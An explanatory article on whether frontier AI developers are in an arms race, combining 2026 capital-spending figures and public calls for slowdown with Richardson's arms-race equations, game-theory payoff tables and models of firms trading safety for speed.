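# Arms-race dynamics among frontier AI developers: public restraint and continued build-up

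## What an arms race is, and who is competing in AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Nearly all of this group consists of a few American and Chinese firms, each trying to keep up with the others or get ahead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked all of them to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", which means holding the growth of AI capability to the speed at which safety work advances. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models within hours of each other, which Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, took as a sign of how heated their rivalry was. Third-quarter capital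 spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was 84% higher than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). None of this broke a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training, and the models released on September 22 were cheaper variants of existing flagships, without a major gain in capability. Still, it is odd that rivals who agree they are all going too fast seem, from outside, to be continuing at much the same speed.

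### Who is competing, and for what

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are each other's closest rivals. Both were preparing to go public in 2026. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a CNBC report, links this to the intensity of their competition. OpenAI is competing for customers and investors, but it is also pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work.

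Anthropic gives a less common reason for wanting to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull the others toward safer practice. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become interested in it. He also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, was skeptical and read the September essay as a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic's hands.

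Google and Meta have large businesses to defend and extend with AI, and they want a share of a market that the research firm Gartner forecasts at $2.59 trillion for 2026, according to IT之家. Musk's xAI, which some reports now call SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic on models, but Anthropic is also a major customer for Musk's data-center capacity, so he earns money from a rival's growth. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. That lets them compete for users on price and availability even when an American company has the strongest model.

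The American and Chinese governments want national power from AI, and each worries about what the other would do with a lead. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America could not pause because China would not. The Chinese government wants, at the least, to avoid permanent second place under rules that Americans wrote. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, attacked Amodei's plan on roughly those grounds.

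### What makes a rivalry an arms race

An arms race is a rivalry in which each side builds up largely because the other does. The textbook case is Britain and Germany before 1914. German shipbuilding alarmed the British, who built more battleships, and Germany built more in response. Two countries that enlarge their navies in the same decade for unrelated reasons, such as one to fight pirates and the other to keep its shipyards busy, are not in an arms race.

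An arms race, unlike a sporting race, has no finish line where everybody stops. A lead is valuable only relative to a rival, who may close it the next year, and then the effort starts again. People who talk about "winning" the AI race usually have a sporting race in mind.

So far, competition in AI has looked more like an arms race than a race with a finish line. In early September 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, which many people had treated as the finish line. No company stopped, and within days OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model stronger than the one it had just launched. The leading companies are also close together. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".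 Some people still argue that there is a finish line, because AI systems are beginning to help build their own successors (recursive self-improvement) and whoever gets this process running first might pull away for good. Even a lead of a few weeks could then be decisive. The record so far doesn't rule this out, and a company that expects a decisive lead will behave as though the finish line were real.

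Ordinary market competition is hard to distinguish from an arms race because firms in any market watch and react to each other. One rough test is to imagine that the rival disappears. A bakery whose competitor closes has more customers to serve and more reason to buy a second oven, while a navy whose enemy scraps its fleet has less reason to build ships. The test helps show whether a company is investing to serve customers or to respond to a rival, but it is imperfect because a company without competitors may also get lazy and invest less.

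Different kinds of competition also harm different people. The economist Ara Kharazian told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war that reduces their ability to profit. Shareholders bear that cost, while customers benefit. A contest in raw capability may instead create a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that any one developer can create and that everyone bears.

AI companies plainly compete in the ordinary sense, and they may also be in an arms race. Spending totals cannot settle whether they are, because a firm reports the same kind of number whether it builds data centers for waiting customers or out of fear of a rival. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found both strong demand for AI and enormous spending on it in the same set of company results.

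### The security dilemma

Fear can drive an arms race even when neither side wants to dominate the other. Suppose a country builds warships purely to protect its trade. Its neighbor can see the ships but can't be sure of their purpose, because ships that protect a convoy can also blockade a port. So the neighbor builds warships too, and the first country now faces a bigger fleet than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

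The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's plan for slowing down insists that Beijing must not overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. To an American, the chip restrictions make a slowdown safe, but they give a Chinese official reason to build a domestic chip industry as fast as possible and to distrust the whole proposal.

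Companies also face this dilemma. If Anthropic trains a stronger model to gain more influence over safety, OpenAI still faces a stronger competitor. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Some protective steps can make a developer safer without threatening anyone else. One is to bring in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-level access to the developer's internal models and research. A new data center cannot reassure a rival in the same way, because its owner can use the same chips to test a model for dangerous behavior or to train a more powerful one. Reassurance also works only on a rival that is afraid, since one that simply wants to be on top will keep building anyway.

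### Five dimensions of competition

"Slowing down" is ambiguous because AI developers compete on several things and can slow on one while speeding up on another. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk followed his endorsement by saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would look restrained to its customers while its research continued at the same pace.

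Five dimensions cover most of the rivalry.

| Dimension | What it means to be ahead | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More and better chips, and the data centers and electricity to run them | A good deal. Listed companies publish their capital spending, and large buildings are hard to hide. The split between serving customers and training new models is private. |
| Research speed | Turning ideas into better models sooner | Little, apart from what companies choose to report about themselves |
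| Unreleased capability | Having the strongest model inside the company | Almost nothing until the company discloses it |
| Public release | Offering customers the best or cheapest model | Nearly everything: dates, prices, performance on public tests |
| Safety effort | Doing more to keep models under control and hard to misuse | Published policies and test reports, but not whether staff follow the procedures every day |

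Newspapers can keep count of public releases. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian daily Amar Ujala, lists 12 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched between October 7 and November 18, and 44 for the year to that point. Nobody could compile such a list for unreleased models. Outsiders know that OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than its September flagship because the company announced that the model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

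A delay inside a company is just as hard to see. When Anthropic said in November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, asked how outsiders would know, since they had not seen the original start date and would not see the new one. Its author accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems fair, though the prospectus is weak evidence of how long the delay was.

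Rivals can verify restraint in public releases much more easily than restraint in research speed or unreleased capabilities, where a lead may matter more.

### Two games with the same moves

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain why rivals who would all prefer to slow down might keep going. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race, and neither knows the other's choice. Racing means advancing capability as fast as resources allow. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on their order.

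A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A cell in the payoff table is an equilibrium if neither player would rather have chosen differently, given what the other chose. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone.

Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
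| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A still races. The same reasoning leads B to race. Both racing is the only equilibrium, and it gives each of them 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

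In the assurance game each player wants to hold back if, and only if, it expects the other to:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). But if B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and mutual racing still is. Two developers can therefore keep racing, and get only 1 each, just because each expects the other to race.

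The only difference between the tables is the gain from racing against a rival that holds back, which was 5 and is now 2. Mutual restraint gives A 3, so if A knew B would hold back, it would do better to race when that gain is above 3 and to hold back when it is below 3. When A is unsure, we can calculate how likely B's restraint must be for A to hold back, provided the sizes of the payoffs are meaningful and not just their order. Let p be the chance that B holds back and g the gain from racing against a restrained rival. Holding back gives A 3p on average, and racing gives gp + (1 − p). For g below 3, holding back is better when p is greater than 1/(4 − g), which is 50% when g is 2, about 67% when g is 2.5, and about 91% when g is 2.9. When g is 3 or more, racing is at least as good for A however likely B is to hold back.

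Much of the public argument about AI is implicitly about the size of g. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" implies that g is very large. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios quotes him. If he is right, even winning an unrestrained race is worth little, and g is low. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which describes the payoff of 0 for whoever holds back alone. That 0, which is in both tables, justifies racing against a rival that races, but it doesn't determine what America would do if China really stopped.

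The two games partly explain why developers in September 2026 called for restraint while continuing to build up. In both games, each player prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so a developer can sincerely call for a general slowdown. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium in both, so the developer may keep racing after making the call. The speeches and the build-up therefore don't reveal which game the companies are in. A developer's choice would be more revealing if it could see its rivals holding back on some dimension and had to decide whether to join them.

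Three questions about the rivalry are therefore open, and the record of 2025 and 2026 bears on each of them:

- Do frontier developers build up because their rivals do, as in an arms race, or mostly because customers and investors reward it?
- When a developer shows restraint in public and keeps investing out of view, which explanation fits best: sincere caution, commercial self-interest, or a hedge against rivals who may not hold back?
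- If developers accept a limit on one dimension, who goes on competing on the others, and on which ones?

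## Whether one side's build-up drives the other's

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War. His arms-race model is still a common starting point for measuring whether one side builds because the other does. The arithmetic is easy, but researchers have found it very hard to confirm the model with real data, and the same difficulties come up with AI.

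### Richardson's equations

Call the two sides' stocks of arms x and y. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

where dx/dt is the speed at which the first side's stock grows. The term ky is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster this side builds, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax is the burden of paying for what it already has, which slows it down. The constant g, which Richardson called grievance, covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's stock. For an AI company it would include customers who are willing to pay. The letters l, b and h do the same jobs for the other side.

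The build-up levels off if ab, the product of the two cost burdens, is greater than kl, the product of the two reaction strengths. If kl is greater and both grievances are positive, each side's increases drive further increases by the other, and both stocks grow without limit.

Suppose both sides have a cost burden of 1, a grievance of 1 and the same reaction strength k. If they start level they stay level, and growth stops when kx − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 1/(1 − k). If they start from nothing and we measure time in years, the stocks develop like this:

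| Reaction strength | Each side's stock after 2 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 17.2 | no limit |

After two years, it would be hard to tell a reaction strength of 0.9, at which growth eventually levels off, from one of 1.1, at which it doesn't. The AI boom is only a few years old, so its early growth is weak evidence of whether it will level off.

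The example also gives a meaning to "largely" in the definition of an arms race. A side whose rival had no arms would stop at 1. With a reaction strength of 0.5 it ends up with 2, so half of its arms are due to the rival. With 0.9 it ends up with 10, and nine-tenths are due to the rival. If both sides' grievances doubled, each side's final stock would also double, to 4 in the first case and 20 in the second, but the share due to the rival would stay the same. So strong customer demand does not rule out an arms race in AI, because rivalry can multiply a build-up that customers started.

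Stability depends on the product kl, so a side that reacts weakly can offset one that reacts strongly. If k is 1.5, l is 0.5 and every other parameter is 1, the product is 0.75 and the stocks settle at 10 and 6. Adding rivals makes the race less stable. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. For example, if three sides each react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, any two of them alone would settle at 2.5. With all three present, each reacts with a combined strength of 1.2, and the stocks grow without limit. There are more than two frontier developers, so a two-player model may make their rivalry look more stable than it is.

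Richardson did not think people had to behave like this. Smith quotes him as saying that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think."

### The evidence from before 1914

Richardson tested the model on the defense budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four budgets totaled £199 million in 1909, £205 million in 1910, £215 million in 1911, £239 million in 1912 and £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total at the time. If the two sides have the same cost burden and the same reaction strength, the equations imply that the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the reaction strength minus the cost burden. The points lie very nearly on a line with a slope of about 0.7 per year. In the model, a positive slope means the race is unstable.

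Extending the line backward gives zero growth at combined spending of £194 million. Richardson, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), took this as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances, which the equations treat as negative grievance, could have offset. The four countries were already spending slightly more than that in 1909. He thought the regularity made the foreign politics of the time look almost mechanical, less predictable than the moon but more predictable than "an unmarried young man."

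Five budgets give only four increases, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Smith also describes a more basic problem, that growth of this shape has many possible causes. Each country's generals and arms makers may push for larger budgets regardless of what other countries spend, or both sides may be responding to a third country. An economic boom or a new technology could also raise everyone's spending at once. The two series may therefore rise together without affecting each other. Richardson himself noted that some wars had no arms race before them.

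Later researchers mostly failed to find Richardson's pattern. Greece and Turkey seemed a promising case, but Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, reported that intensive work with regressions had found little evidence of a Richardson-style race. They instead treated the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or a low share of military spending. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found a long-run link between the two countries' spending, but not the kind Richardson's equations require. India and Pakistan fit the model better from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers also have to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a time lag and much else, and Smith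 warns that they can keep adjusting these until the result agrees with what they already believed.

Historians can look at what governments feared and planned, but they disagree too. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, argues that German fear of Russian arms and British fear of the German navy contributed heavily to the First World War. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues instead that the build-up came from the strategies the great powers had chosen. Britain's pre-war policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined is unusually direct evidence that countries reacted to each other. It is better evidence than two countries building up at the same time, because it committed Britain in advance to responding to other countries' shipbuilding.

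### What the AI spending curves can tell us

Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $250 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2024. They spent $410 billion in 2025. In January 2026, the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year. After first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Later revisions barely changed the total, which was between $720 billion and $740 billion at the end of October.

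These totals give two increases, of $160 billion and about $320 billion. Any two points lie on a straight line, so Richardson's method would fit them whether or not the companies were reacting to each other. Taken literally, the line predicts that the increase will double again and that the companies will spend almost $1.4 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. If he is right, spending will grow more slowly than in Richardson's unstable race, but the companies might still be reacting to each other and be held back by a shortage of money, chips or electricity.

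The four companies differ more than the total suggests. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with cloud results from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Microsoft's quarterly spending comes from a Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Growth in cloud sales | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
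|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | +39% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | +103% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | +48% | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | no public cloud business | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Demand from cloud customers does not seem to explain all of the growth in spending, because spending did not always grow fastest where cloud sales did. Amazon's cloud sales grew more slowly than Microsoft's, but its spending grew far faster. This is also true of its cloud division alone, where spending roughly doubled. Meta spent 80% more, though it has no public cloud to rent out. However, these figures cover only one quarter at four companies, and some of the spending may be for later sales, since companies have to build before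 they can sell.

Another difficulty is that Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their computing power to other companies, including frontier developers. Oracle, a fifth large builder, has $664 billion in contracted future revenue and builds data centers for OpenAI and Meta, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). An order from OpenAI is ordinary customer demand to Oracle, but if OpenAI placed the order because it feared falling behind Anthropic, the data center is also part of an arms race.

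### Other explanations for the same curves

The simplest explanation is that customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Business Standard reports that Google has said it cannot meet the demand for its data centers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the spending a response to a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that customers who invest in AI also buy more of Amazon's other cloud services. His remarks are weak evidence of his motives, because he was talking to investors, who would rather hear about customers than about fear of a rival, but the sales are growing fast.

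Customer demand explains the construction of data centers better than it explains the push for ever stronger models. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) reports that many businesses now choose AI that is good enough rather than the best. In a September survey of 200 companies, cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of enterprise use, up from 23% a year before. A cloud company can profit whichever model its customers run. But the shift to cheaper models weakens the commercial case for OpenAI and Anthropic to spend so much to stay at the frontier, unless they expect much larger gains later.

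Falling AI prices could also make every company expand at once, because customers may use so much more AI that total demand for computing rises. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) adds that the ingredients for a boom were already in place when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and huge amounts of text existed in digital form. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Companies could have noticed the same opportunity independently, so this is a plausible common cause of the kind that worried Richardson's critics.

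Spare cash is a less convincing explanation for 2026 than for earlier years. In the first nine months, the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle doubled to $556.9 billion, while the cash their businesses generated rose 29% to $542.9 billion. They spent more than they generated for the first time since 2011, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), which relays a Reuters analysis. They cut share buybacks by 83%, and Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

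Investors were not rewarding the spending by then either. The big four lost about $900 billion of market value in a day after their October results, but they kept their spending plans. That suggests a stronger motive than pleasing shareholders, although the companies could not have changed course quickly anyway. Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

Shortages of chips and power also affect the spending curves. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had expected. It told investors that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late and that its overall plans had not changed. Meta attributed one of its spending increases in 2026 partly to higher component prices, so some of the extra money bought no extra computing power. When supplies are short, spending depends on what suppliers can deliver, and a company's reaction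 to its rival may appear in its orders before it appears in its spending.

These explanations can all be true together, but they make different predictions about what a company does when a rival cuts back:

| Main cause of a company's spending | What it should do when a rival cuts its plans |
|---|---|
| Customer demand | Build more, to serve customers the rival turns away |
| Shortage of chips and power | Build more, with supplies the rival gave up |
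| Cheaper capability | Carry on as before |
| Available capital | Carry on, unless investors have become more cautious about everyone |
| Reaction to the rival | Build less |

For a fair test, the rival would have to cut back for a reason of its own, such as a fire or a lawsuit. A recession would not work because every company would cut back at once. Researchers would also need to know when each company ordered chips and electricity, when it learned of its rival's plans, and how it split computing power between training and serving customers. Companies keep most of this private. Board papers that tied a company's building plans to a rival's would be even better evidence, because they would be equivalent to Britain's naval rule.

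### Reactions in releases and research

Release dates are public, so they can be checked for signs that companies are reacting to each other, but there are now so many releases that some will coincide by chance. The Amar Ujala count was 44 models from four companies in the first 322 days of 2026. If each company had launched 11 of them on random days, we would expect rivals to launch on the same day about twice, and rather more often if they avoided weekends. So the OpenAI and Anthropic launches that came within hours of each other in September are not strong evidence that either company was reacting to the other.

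Evidence that a company had moved a launch forward because of a rival would be more informative. Second Thoughts mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5, a model from the first half of 2026, without much polish. A rushed launch would be consistent with pressure from a rival, but this is only speculation, and a company may also hurry because it needs the revenue.

The evidence from research is better. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would help. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), the release confirmed that it did, even though OpenAI revealed little about its methods, and competitors redirected their efforts toward a goal they now knew was achievable. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.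 Meta then reportedly set up engineering war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had done it. We can trace the reaction from one company to the next, although it concerns what they worked on, not how much they spent.

Google also seems to have reacted to chatbots at some cost to itself. The Business Times reports that Google put more AI into its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, and that the feature's popularity has made search less profitable. Advertising on search and related channels brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue, so Google would have had much less reason to disturb that business without rival chatbots. Still, a defensive reaction like this can be part of ordinary competition, as when a newspaper starts a website.

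Google, Microsoft and Amazon have profitable businesses outside AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on it almost entirely and so have more to fear from a rival's build-up. Smith recalls a principle from the biology of predators and prey, in which the fox is running for its dinner and the rabbit for its life. We should therefore expect OpenAI and Anthropic to react most strongly, and the capital spending of the big cloud companies may not show these reactions.

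### The case that AI is not an arms race

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of an AI race is mistaken. They were writing mainly about America and China, but most of their reasons apply to companies too. AI has no finish line, they say, and one country could secure a lasting victory over another only by conquering or permanently disabling it. Knowledge also leaks through published papers, staff who change jobs, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore help its rivals advance too. Customers can also switch between models fairly easily, so being first may not bring lasting dominance.

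AI development has no finish line, which is a good reason to doubt that any developer can win. But arms races have no finish line either, so the lack of one isn't evidence against developers reacting to each other.

When knowledge leaks to rivals, a lead becomes less valuable, which should reduce the temptation to race. But catching up also becomes cheaper, and in Richardson's model a lower cost burden means a bigger build-up. With a reaction strength of 0.5 and a grievance of 1, cutting both sides' cost burden from 1 to 0.6 raises each side's final stock from 2 to 10. Which effect is larger depends on how much a company can gain during a lead of a few months, and nobody has measured that well.

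Leakage also matters more for ideas than for computing power. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because they depend on industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. Large data centers are partly similar. Even where ideas spread, followers may not overtake the leaders. Second Thoughts judged in the second quarter of 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed ahead for several years, even though Google, Meta and xAI could also spend billions on models.

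AI developers can be in an arms race even though AI is mostly a civilian product, because the definition of an arms race depends on why the rivals build, and they can react to each other over civilian products too. Still, customers benefit from a data center even if its owner built it out of fear, which is a good reason not to assume that an AI arms race is as wasteful as a naval one. Richardson came to think that peaceful dealings mattered, and in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* he changed the meaning of x from preparedness for war to threats minus co-operation, counting trade and travel as co-operation. By that measure, AI companies are less hostile than their spending suggests, since they rent each other data centers and pay to use each other's models.

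The objection is hardest to settle for recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns because hardware and electricity will eventually become bottlenecks, so they think a rival whose systems also began improving themselves would soon catch up. If returns increase instead, Richardson's model may be wrong. Smith describes work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator on weapons with increasing returns, where the strongest side's advantage grows and weaker sides have a reason to turn to other technologies. The rivalry can then settle at more than one level of arms, and an arms control agreement might move it from a high level to a low one. Chinese developers' emphasis on cheap, efficient models looks a little like a weaker side's response, though it may simply be a good way to win customers.

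Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race can create one by setting off a security dilemma. This could happen only if the rivals were reacting to each other, so their argument is that racing is a mistake, and it leaves open whether anyone is racing. Dropping race language could help in an assurance game by changing what each side expects of the other, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

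## Why firms race toward a danger they share

Economists and philosophers have built several models in which fear of an AI disaster slows the race much less than one would hope, even though a disaster would probably harm the firm that caused it along with everyone else. A firm that slows down reduces its chance of winning the extra profit or power that goes to the leader, and a rival can still cause a disaster that harms it.

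### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put this argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with three numbers:

- Capability, c, is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
- Safety level, s, is the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster. The team chooses it, anywhere from 0 to 1.
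- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another team. It also runs from 0 to 1.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A team therefore doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

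Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety level to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is its payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

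s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake. In the original paper, it therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by losing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could overtake it with safety of 0.4 and get a payoff of 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

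The formula gives the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. If both teams choose at the same moment, there are also worse Nash equilibria. In one, the follower takes no precautions, which forces the leader down to a safety level of 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

Close races are the most dangerous. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.05 leaves the leader with a safety level of only 0.1. So if Dario Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, this model gives little reason for reassurance. Lower enmity would help. If it fell to 0.2, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could maintain complete safety.

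Extra teams make the race closer, because the top two of five teams are usually nearer to each other in capability than two teams competing alone. If every capability between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

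*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every firm equally. If a follower could escape the leader's disaster, it would have more reason to stay behind.

### Racing when winning is a loss

In that model, somebody always builds the AI, so a team never compares winning with a world in which nobody builds it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Each firm in their model splits limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves the firm's chance of being first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to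 cause a catastrophe.

There is also a critical number of firms above which a firm can expect to lose, rather than gain, from reaching AGI, but the firms race anyway.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the firm that deploys it first gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If it isn't, it causes a catastrophe that costs each firm 20. Deploying it costs 1 either way. The firm that deploys first can expect 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, and the other can expect −8 because it shares the catastrophe. Both would do better if neither deployed AGI, since each would then get 0. But a firm that is sure its rival will go ahead would rather deploy first and expect −3 than hold back and expect −8. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the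 market, so they "may as well participate".

In this model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. They reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the resources on safety, and increase it when there are more. Limiting access to chips could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous and a race between many firms safer. Nobody knows whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number, so we can't use the model to determine whether the companies' chip purchases are making a catastrophe more likely.

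The model complicates the explanation of public restraint, because firms that expect to lose from the race would gain from a limit that binds every developer at once. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm may support regulation because it would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. So a chief executive could sincerely call for a slowdown out of commercial self-interest alone.

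### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first appeared December 2025) argues that firms might not stop racing even if the possible catastrophe were very bad. Tan starts from the theory of real options, which treats an investment as something a firm may make now or later. When a firm can't undo an investment and doesn't know how it will turn out, waiting is usually valuable because the firm can learn more first. Waiting is less valuable when a rival might get there first.

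Tan compares the payoffs of the firm that deploys AGI first and the firm that follows. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each firm, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

First firm: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second firm: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. The gain from being first is πV − I, however large D is. Here is the earlier example with three different costs of catastrophe:

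| Cost of catastrophe to each firm | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 20 | −3 | −8 | 5 |
| 50 | −15 | −20 | 5 |

In this example, being first is better than being second whenever AGI is worth more than 1.7. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, deploying AGI has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 15. Between 1.7 and 15, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", a firm would deploy to beat its rival even though it expected a loss. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 50, the upper end of the range rises to 35 and the lower end stays at 1.7. A larger shared loss therefore widens the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss.

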